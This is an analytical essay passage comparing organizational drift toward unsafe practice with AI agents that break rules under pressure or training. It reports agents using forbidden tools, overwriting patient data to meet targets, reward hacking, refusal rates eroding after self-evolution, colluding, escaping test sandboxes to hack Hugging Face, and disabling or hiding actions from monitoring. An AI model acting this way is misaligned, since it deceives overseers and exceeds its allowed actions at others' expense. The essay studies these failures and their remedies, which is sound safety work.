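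The improvement is also in dispute. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The safer reading is that competition did not make these plants noticeably less safe, though even this is not proven, because such noisy figures could hide a small harm. The finding still seriously challenges the view that commercial pressure always reduces safety, since critics had predicted harm before the sales and no noticeable harm appeared.

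### Is it drift?

The claim that pressure works through gradual drift has the least statistical support. A 2023 systematic review covered 33 studies of the normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the review found consistent evidence of the process in all five industries. They infer that it is characteristic of organizations that manage risk under competition, regardless of industry.

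The review is not enough to support that inference because it was qualitative, meaning that it collected and sorted descriptions of how something happens. It can show that people in five industries recognize the pattern, which makes it unlikely that what Vaughan described is peculiar to NASA. But studies that set out to examine normalized deviance will mostly find some. To test whether pressure causes it, a researcher would have to follow organizations under more and less pressure, including those where standards held, and a qualitative review does not provide that comparison.

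The injury studies do not fill the gap because they compare years or quarters of higher and lower pressure, whereas Rasmussen's model of drift predicts that danger will keep growing even if pressure stays the same. In the metal mines, injuries rose soon after prices did, which looks more like managers reacting to a new price than standards slowly loosening. The effect of debt fits drift a little better because it appeared one and two years later, about as one would expect if machines wear out and training lapses. But worn machines do not show that anyone had come to regard the wear as normal.

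The support for drift therefore comes from cases, and of the four accidents only Challenger fits it closely.

A better test is possible because organizations document much of their departure from safety rules. The Columbia investigators counted shuttle waivers after the accident, but anyone with access to the records could have done so in any earlier year. If a regulator collected such counts from every organization it oversees, and recorded their budgets and deadlines at the same time, researchers could test whether waivers accumulate faster under pressure. They would not need to wait for an accident to decide which organizations to study.

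## Whether AI agents loosen their constraints over rounds of training

With AI agents, researchers can train copies of the same model under different conditions and count how often each copy breaks a rule. Nobody can make a similar comparison for the shuttle program, because it can't be run again on an easier schedule to see whether fewer waivers pile up.

An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs or sending messages. Developers often train agents with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for the result of a task, not for how the agent reached it. In each training round, the current version of the model attempts many tasks and a program scores the results. The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior,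 to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

If agents drift as organizations can, rule-breaking should rise from one checkpoint to the next, in steps small enough for each version to pass review. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, called alignment drift, that builds up over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly at any single step. The survey cites a simulation in which behavior diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

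To detect gradual drift, an experiment has to test the same agent repeatedly as it learns. Many experiments instead put a fully trained model under pressure during a single task. Others let an agent consult a record of its past tasks but do not update its weights.

### How rewarding success can spread a violation

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 percent of its attempts at a task. The rule-breaking attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the rest. The developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the next version to reproduce their mix of rule-breaking and rule-following.

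Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 break the rule, and 90 of those succeed. Of the 9,900 that keep it, 5,940 succeed. The next version therefore breaks the rule in 90 of every 6,030 attempts, or about 1.5 percent. The odds of rule-breaking, meaning the number of violations for each compliant attempt, grow by the same factor every round:

new odds = old odds × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = old odds × 1.5

The table shows how often the agent breaks the rule after several rounds, and what happens if the developer finds some of the successful violations and discards them before training.

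| Training rounds | No violations discarded | One in five discarded | Half discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 2.5% | 0.24% |
| 10 | 37% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 57% | 8% | 0.03% |

The first increases in violations are hard to detect. A reviewer who ran each version on 200 tasks would expect two violations from the original agent and three from its successor, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over ten rounds the agent's overall success rate rises from 60 to 71 percent, so a chart of its performance would show steady progress.

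Discarding a third of the violations holds the rate of rule-breaking level, because 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1, and discarding more reverses the trend. This threshold depends on how much breaking the rules improves the chance of success. On harder tasks, where compliant attempts succeed only 10 percent of the time, the odds of rule-breaking grow ninefold each round. Rule-breaking then goes from 1 percent to 8, 45 and 88 percent in three rounds, and the developer would have to discard almost nine violations in ten to hold it level. The same process can therefore erode compliance slowly or within a few rounds, depending on how hard it is to succeed within the rules.

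The calculation assumes that the next version copies the surviving mix exactly, whereas real training moves a model only part of the way and often optimizes for other goals at the same time. It also holds both success rates fixed, although training should improve compliant attempts too, and the violation loses its advantage once compliant attempts succeed 90 percent of the time. It assumes that the score does not depend on whether the agent follows the rule. The agent also has to break the rule occasionally from the start, since a behavior that never occurs cannot earn a reward. The figures show that rule-breaking can spread without anyone deciding to allow it, but they are not a forecast for any real system.

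### Pressure within a single task

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, added strict rules to three existing sets of agent tasks and to a medical scenario, then gave the agents requests that conflicted with the rules. In one case, a user had to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule banned air travel. The agent looked up every train, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried several alternatives, and then chose a flight "as an exception". Given the same conflict without urgent language, the agent declined and explained that no permitted route existed.

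GPT-4o satisfied 71 percent of constraints under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while the share of tasks in which it reached the goal rose from 61 to 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, from 69 to 47 percent, and it reached the goal less often. Only two of the five models tested reached more goals under pressure, so breaking constraints did not reliably help models reach their goals.

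Jiang and Tang's figures only weakly support their conclusion that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline because capable models write more elaborate justifications for breaking a rule. GPT-4o lost 23 percent of its low-pressure adherence, and Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the comparison, lost 24 percent. Llama-3-70B lost only 8 percent, although its justifications scored more than twice as high as Qwen3-8B's on the paper's rationalization scale.

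In a preliminary test with travel-planning tasks extended to more than 50 steps and no corrections, the agents' adherence to their rules fell even without urgent messages. This somewhat resembles drift within a single task, but an agent may also lose track of a rule it read 50 steps earlier, which is closer to forgetting.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a much larger test, gave 12 models a choice between a safe tool and a forbidden one. The researchers told each agent that either tool would complete its task, then made the safe tool fail every time. They followed up with up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about deadlines, money or the agent's possible replacement. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent with it.

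Part of this increase may come from the length of the test. An agent under pressure could go through 13 stages, and using the forbidden tool at any of them counted as a failure. GPT-4o failed in 4.7 percent of scenarios without pressure. If it had that same chance of failing at each of 13 stages, it would fail in 46.5 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³), close to the actual 46.1 percent. The same calculation gives about 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which actually failed in 77.8 percent, so extra chances to fail do not explain its result well on their own.

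The failures often came suddenly. For some models, including GPT-4o, more than 90 percent of the uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message. However, GPT-4o also gave up at about half of the stages, so its next action would often have followed a message anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to its maximum failure rate by the fourth message.

Performance targets can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; later updated with models from 2026) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent could meet its target by breaking a rule. One agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. Without evidence, it described the other 25 patients' test results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them with qualifying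 values.

Across 12 models, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20. Each scenario had two versions, one with an order to achieve the result and one with only a description of how much depended on it. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 69 percent of runs with orders and 56 percent without, while GPT-5.5 broke them slightly more often without orders. Small changes in setting had large effects. Models misbehaved in 66.7 percent of runs when they checked statistics for a journal submission, but in 4.5 percent when they did a similar check for a grant renewal.

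All three experiments leave the model's weights unchanged, and the model carries nothing over from one scenario to the next. The experiments are good evidence that a trained agent may break a rule when following it would prevent the agent from reaching its goal, but they cannot show whether training made this more likely.

### Learning from a record of past tasks

Some agents keep a record of their actions in earlier tasks and the results, and use it in later ones. Their situation is closer to that of an organization with a flight history.

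*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with math problems that an agent could solve by reasoning alone, for a penalty of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, for a penalty of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using on a hard problem if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points, but on an easy problem it had to add about 42 points, so skipping it was often sensible. The researchers let the agents build up a history of easy problems, then tested them on hard ones.

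One version of the agent had been trained with a bonus for using the tool. Its use of the tool on hard problems fell in every round, from 57 percent with no history to 17 percent after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent. The largest drop came in the first round. Despite the paper's title, the decline was steady, with no obvious tipping point. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, dropped at first and then leveled off. Neither was breaking a safety rule, though, so the experiment is better evidence about how habits form than about how constraints fail.

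In a second experiment by Han and colleagues, the spread of violations depended heavily on whether the early ones succeeded. Eight agents each decided whether to collude, and collusion benefited them only if enough of them joined in. When two or four were enough, early successes led more agents to collude in later rounds. In one run, the number colluding rose from five to seven to eight. When six or eight were needed, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero by the third round.

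Violations can also appear abruptly after a long quiet period. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until the test at round 60, which showed a collapse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so a single answer moved the result by ten percentage points, and the change may look sharper than it was. Still, the explanation from the logs is believable, and one accepted departure became the basis for the next, much as in the cycle Vaughan described at NASA.

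The same researchers gave a coding agent three rounds of software repairs and let it summarize the strategies that had worked. Given those notes, the agent refused 54.4 percent of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4 percent before. They measured the refusal rate only before and after, so it is unknown whether the change was gradual.

### Changes during training itself

The clearest evidence of gradual change in a model's weights also comes from Shao and colleagues. They trained two small models for 200 steps on coding problems the models generated themselves, and tested the models' responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell as training went on.

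The researchers drew smoothed curves through their results, which can make an irregular decline look even. They also started from base models, which have usually had little of the safety training that commercial assistants receive, so the result may not carry over to those assistants.

The selection calculation does not explain this decline, because no violation earned a reward. The problems the models set themselves contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a developer who searched the training data for bad examples would have found none to remove. Training on one skill seems to have weakened a behavior that the training neither used nor tested, much as a crew may forget an emergency drill it no longer practices.

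Reward hacking means earning reward in training by a route the designers did not intend, such as writing a program that recognizes the test questions instead of solving the problem. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures separately whether a model passes the visible tests and whether it has solved the task. Some, but not all, of the models learned to cheat during training. The cheating carried over to programming problems outside the original exercise, where 14 percent of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

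Researchers often treat reward hacking as starting at a particular point in training. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict that point, found that hacking started earlier when the model attempted each task more times. This makes sense if a cheat has to occur by chance before a reward can reinforce it. Hacking also started earlier when training moved from easy tasks to hard ones than under many other orders. One possible reason is that honest solutions become rare once the hard tasks begin, so training has few of them to reinforce instead of a cheat. In the calculation above, a low success rate for compliant attempts has this effect.

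Teaching a model good behavior beforehand may not prevent the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took models that had gone through character training, which is meant to give a model stable rules or values, and trained them on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Despite the character training, the models cheated on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions and so could be passed only by cheating.

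Outcome-based training can also leave violations in place while the agent gets better at its job. In *RLVP* (2026), agents had to follow rules that did not affect whether they succeeded, such as reading a file before changing it. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every attempt. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trained simulated delivery agents using their earnings as the reward. Their income rose by 38 percent, but they still ran 1.8 red lights and hit 2.8 obstacles per shift. Both results describe agents after training, so they show that violations can remain under an outcome reward, but not that violations built up gradually.

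Comparing successive commercial models is a rougher test because developers change many things between versions. Li and colleagues tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only two changes were too large to attribute to chance, and both were increases, from 40.0 to 62.8 percent between Grok 4.1 and 4.20 and from 6.3 to 21.2 percent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. If training generally pushed agents toward breaking rules, we would expect violations to rise in more families. But developers also add safety training, which could hide this effect, and two versions per family are too few to distinguish a slow trend from a single jump.

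Gradual drift in agents is therefore possible, and researchers have observed something like it in small models and in agents with a record of easy tasks. Sudden changes are at least as well documented. No experiment described here followed a leading commercial model through its training and found rule-breaking rising in small steps that each passed review.

### How far the comparison with organizations holds

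Rasmussen's model of drift fits agents in training better than Vaughan's account of NASA does. In Rasmussen's model, workers tend to keep the variations that save money or effort. Reinforcement learning is designed to work in much the same way, by reinforcing attempts that score well. Either process can lead to violations that nobody intended.

The pressure on AI agents is only partly comparable to the pressure on people in organizations. The urgent messages in the experiments resemble a manager asking about a launch date, but no budget or career depends on the agent's answer. During training, the score rewards whatever works, so an agent could learn to skip a check without ever being told about a deadline. In this respect, a task that is hard to complete within the rules creates more pressure than an urgent message.

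Success encourages violations in both organizations and AI training, but it does so in different ways, and this is the most serious flaw in the comparison. When a shuttle returned with burned O-rings, somebody had to interpret the damage, and Roger Boisjoly and his managers disagreed about what it meant. In outcome-based training, the reward makes a successful violation more likely without any such interpretation, even if the agent's own written reasoning called the violation wrong. An attempt that nearly caused a disaster earns the same score as one that was safe throughout if both reach the goal. Better arguments about what a near miss means might have changed NASA's decisions, but they will not change the effect of a training run unless somebody changes the reward.

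The agents' standard also seems to change less than NASA's did. By Vaughan's account, the managers she studied had come to believe that the damage was acceptable. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered "no" over 99 percent of the time on average, yet many then used it under pressure. In the study by Li and colleagues, models later graded their own runs, and seven of the 11 that had broken rules rated at least 82 percent of their own violations as unethical.

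A model that can state a rule when asked may not have used that rule when it chose a tool, so its answer is not enough to show that agents are closer to amoral calculation. Renaming the forbidden tool raised o4-mini's rate of misuse from 15.8 to 59.3 percent, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same. The new name would not have affected an agent that was weighing those consequences.

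Agents can also pick up a looser standard from other agents. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), some agents received a message from another agent that described cheating, while others were paired with an agent that sent no message. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent of those that received the message justified it as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4 percent of those that did not. One referred to a "team norm" that it knew of only from the other agent's message. The effect varied widely between models and reached 35.6 percent in DeepSeek. This is the closest match to normalization of deviance in any of the experiments, though most of the cheating agents gave no such excuse. The study also tested the effect of a message rather than of repeated training.

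The written rationalizations of agents and people look similar. The relabeling of patients in the clinical trial resembles an engineer's argument for keeping a part that does not meet its specification. Sehwag and colleagues found that agents most often justified using the forbidden tool as necessary to complete the task, and least often as good for the wider organization. But Jiang and Tang cite earlier research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its action. Human testimony has the same problem, though when investigating people, investigators can at least look for memos written before anyone knew the outcome.

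Unlike NASA, developers can test today's model and an old checkpoint on identical tasks, so they don't have to compare each version only with the last. In the selection example, a reviewer with 200 test tasks would see about 14 violations after five rounds, compared with two from the original, and would probably notice the increase. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* shows how few resources researchers need to make this kind of comparison in a small experiment.

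 The 2026 paper describes training runs of 500 steps in which the researchers saved and tested a checkpoint every 25 steps.

An old checkpoint helps only if the test tasks provoke the violation. If the agent has found a new way around a rule, both versions may pass the tests. In the example, going back to the old version would also lower the success rate again.

### Measures that reduce violations

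Researchers have measured the effect of several remedies, some applied during training and others while the agent works.

| Measure | Tested by | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for violations during training | *RLVP* | 3.71 violations per attempt | 0.66 |
| Penalty for red lights during training | *DeliveryGym* | 1.8 per shift | About 0.7 |
| Penalty for collisions during training | *DeliveryGym* | 2.8 per shift | About 1.3 |
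| Extra safety training after self-training | Shao and colleagues | 59.5% of responses safe | 62.75% |
| Instruction to treat stored notes as reference only | Shao and colleagues | 54.4% of harmful requests refused | 66.9% |
| Instruction to check outside software before adopting it | Shao and colleagues | 7.3% of malicious software refused | 69.0% |
| Hiding urgency and setbacks from the part that plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jiang and Tang | 47% of constraints met under pressure | 56% |
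| The same, GPT-4o | Jiang and Tang | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Asking the agent to criticize its own plan, GPT-4o | Jiang and Tang | 54.5% | 52.9% |

The rows measure different things, so the remedies can't be ranked from them. Penalties during training removed more than half of the violations in each case, while the effects of instructions varied widely. Asking GPT-4o to review its own plan did not help. The extra safety training recovered only part of what self-training had lost, which suggests that a constraint is easier to keep than to restore.

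Penalties do not always reduce output. The delivery agents earned 14 percent more with penalties than when they trained on earnings alone. Similarly, some American reactors ran more and had fewer fires once their owners had to compete. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) also found that safety training reduced profitable violations, while the agents did more legitimate work than before. In one pair of tests, when the researchers allowed an agent to use more outside resources, its requests rose from 9 to 17 without any violations, so it had not learned to avoid those resources. The tests were small, with 48 attempts per setting.

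Telling agents that they are being monitored may not make them more likely to follow instructions. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, 6.3 percent of agents that were told a chat channel was monitored broke an instruction about posting there, compared with 3.2 percent of the other agents. However, only 60 agents posted anything, and most of the posts came from one model.

A penalty also works only on violations that a person or program can detect. The selection example assumed that the developer catches violations at random. Suppose instead that the agent has two ways of breaking the rule, each used in 0.5 percent of attempts, and that the checker always catches one and never the other. The checker still catches half of the violations at first. But the undetected kind keeps its advantage, and after ten rounds it occurs in about 23 percent of attempts, instead of the 0.06 percent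 in the table.

Inspecting only the submissions a detector flags does not show how many hacks it misses. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* reports that its researchers inspected 400 submissions their test labeled as reward hacking, and that all 400 were. This is strong evidence that the test rarely flags an honest solution. To estimate how many hacks it misses, they would also have to inspect a sample of the submissions it passed.

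## Whether AI developers show the same organizational pattern

AI developers choose what to reward in training and which violations to look for, but those choices will not help for long if the companies relax their own safety rules under pressure. Barkett and colleagues (September 2026) think AI companies are prone to this because they face the same conditions that preceded Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

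### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organizational failure: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. Each of their historical cases mainly illustrates one mechanism, but they believe AI companies show all four at once.

The pressure on AI developers comes from competition among a few companies and from rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues say it has already shifted the burden of proof onto people who argue for caution. Three of the four works they cite for this claim were published in 2018 or earlier, so those works cannot show how AI companies make decisions now. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, is a better source. According to Fortune (2025), he complained that a company blog post on safety favored releasing models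 unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was criticizing the post, though, and not a particular release.

False assurance arises when a company treats good test scores and earlier harmless releases as evidence that its next model is safe. NASA reasoned this way about the shuttle, and the reasoning is even weaker when each model can do more than the one before. But the paper's main recent example, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026, is a poor example of false assurance because it happened during testing and was blamed mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released.

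As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite the resignations of safety researchers. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in 2024 complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say exactly why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). These departures are evidence of pressure, but they do not show that information failed to reach managers.

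The last mechanism describes AI companies accurately, but its name is misleading. The companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees checked compliance for the FAA. The FAA, however, had delegated some of its authority to those employees. AI companies have never had a regulator with that kind of authority, so there was little oversight to erode.

Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". The resignations and policy revisions could reflect normalization of deviance or companies learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is an anomaly. AI companies also know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and some of them publicize those risks widely. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness is not enough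 if the organization stays the same, though they concede that this is hard to verify.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that a new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

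This change is the best single piece of evidence for Barkett and colleagues' prediction that a drifting company will write exceptions for competition into its policies. Under the new version, a rival's progress can remove a reason to stop even if the danger is unchanged. One defense of the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

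Anthropic, however, changed its pledge openly and in one step rather than gradually getting used to small breaches of it, so this was not normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. The change was more like Congress exempting Boeing's late aircraft from the cockpit requirement than like NASA accepting burned O-rings.

### Warnings before the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model.

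OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. That is a sensible aim for a test, but it left the company relying heavily on the models' isolation from the internet, which had already failed. An internal team had noticed by May 26 that models were reaching the internet (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*), but OpenAI let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The company later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

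The decision resembles NASA's handling of the foam strike in October 2002, when managers knew about a failure and did not delay the next launch. It looks less like the O-ring history, because weeks passed rather than years, and there is no sign of repeated reviews that each accepted slightly more risk.

Two employees had also warned top executives by e-mail, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a September 29 New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The report said the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, and that they added no security measures.

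The employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen messages. If its report is right, it is the most direct evidence of schedule pressure at an AI company. It also counts against structural secrecy as the explanation, because the warning reached top executives. The conduct it describes is closer to amoral calculation than anything in the Challenger record, although the e-mails were about weak monitoring and nothing in the passage suggests that the executives expected an attack.

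California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and said the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Bonta's claim doesn't depend only on hindsight, because OpenAI's team had seen the models escape in May.

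OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This makes it more plausible that the problem is industry-wide and not due to OpenAI's culture alone.

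### Is there a standard to deviate from?

Normalization of deviance requires an established standard to deviate from. NASA's standard for its boosters was that no hot gas should touch the O-rings. AI development is so new that it has few settled standards, so one could object that the concept doesn't apply to AI companies.

Barkett and colleagues accept that AI developers lack a mature standard and think this makes matters worse, because a practice that ought to look deviant becomes the standard. They may be right, but this makes their theory harder to test, because both visible departures from a standard and the absence of one would count as evidence for it.

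Cybersecurity, a neighboring field, does have standards. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that many cybersecurity specialists see the 2026 incidents as a failure to take basic precautions. They largely agree, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they do not think those methods will be enough for more capable agents. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies govern themselves.

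Their account describes neglect more than drift, which is the gradual abandonment of a precaution. A company that never adopted the precaution needs a different remedy, because it would have to build the habit for the first time.

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in the fall of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reported. He objected to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens its safeguards when problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with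 experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

Robinson called this a new need, saying that AI systems had become far more dangerous than those of even six months earlier. In an exchange reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that safety practices that had worked a year before were no longer sufficient. If they are right, OpenAI could have kept its practices the same and still lost safety margin. In Rasmussen's model, the limit of safety would have moved closer to the work while the work stayed in place. Counting relaxed rules would not reveal this loss, because OpenAI would not have relaxed any. Mowshowitz disagrees that the need is new and thinks companies should have prepared earlier.

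Brundage now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way, but he objects that they release systems with flaws they already know about, which speeds up shipping without helping them learn faster. Another OpenAI employee replied that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment is how people found out. That defense applies to unexpected problems, but not to the tests that continued after May 26, when OpenAI already knew that its isolation could fail.

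### Pauses and outside checks

Both companies gave up some output after the summer's incidents. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI in September shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

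OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models after one gained limited internet access on September 20. It had teams of agents look for ways out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In May, OpenAI had let its tests continue after a similar escape. NASA did not ground the shuttle over burned O-rings until it lost Challenger, so the September pause is fairly good evidence that OpenAI had learned something since May.

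It is unclear whether 11 days was long enough. On October 22 two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses found in an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring.

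On November 18, OpenAI said it would require stronger evidence of a model's good behavior throughout training, in documents called safety cases, even though this would slow releases. It also described a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Safety cases put the burden of proof back on the people who want to proceed, as Barkett and colleagues recommend, but they will work only if somebody is willing to reject one when a release is late.

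That month OpenAI also gave four outside evaluators access to its internal models and monitoring systems and promised public reports. It acknowledged that the arrangement supported its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Access and public reports can expose a problem, but they don't give evaluators the power to stop work, which the Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority to have.

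### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company that changes its safety policies is learning or normalizing deviance. If it is learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive.

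| Change in 2026 | What it followed or responded to | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Competition | Looser |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Attacks by its models during tests | Stricter |
| OpenAI stops training for 11 days | A model's escape onto the internet | Stricter |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Stricter |
| OpenAI admits four outside evaluators | Incidents and political pressure | Stricter |

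By this test, most of the year's changes look like learning. But these are only the changes that made news, and all the stricter ones came after incidents that publicly embarrassed the companies. NASA's reforms after Challenger weakened within a few years, and nobody knows yet whether the AI companies' new rules will last longer.

It also matters whether a company sets its thresholds before it knows the results. On September 1, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model met its written threshold for "Critical" hacking ability and required stronger safeguards. The threshold worked as a limit written in advance should, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework in August, when it already knew that Astra was close to the threshold. The new monitoring added about 20 percent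 computing overhead, which suggests that OpenAI was tightening its rules. But a company that can rewrite a limit when it already knows a result could loosen the limit next time.

On November 30, OpenAI called for common rules requiring developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The rules were meant partly to keep careful companies from losing business to others. Such rules would remove the best argument for Anthropic's exception, but so far they are only a proposal.

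For now, each company can waive its own rules. Under Anthropic's policy, the company judges whether its own lead is significant. AI companies also do not appear to publish a count of their waivers. Their closest equivalent to a shuttle waiver is a decision to run a powerful model with its safeguards off. A dated list of those decisions, each with the reasons and the approver's name, would show whether they become more common as a release approaches.

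The list would also need the total number of tests, because California's 80 incidents would be 8 percent of 1,000 tests but only 0.08 percent of 100,000. The outside evaluators could compile these figures from OpenAI's records and publish them if their agreements allow it.
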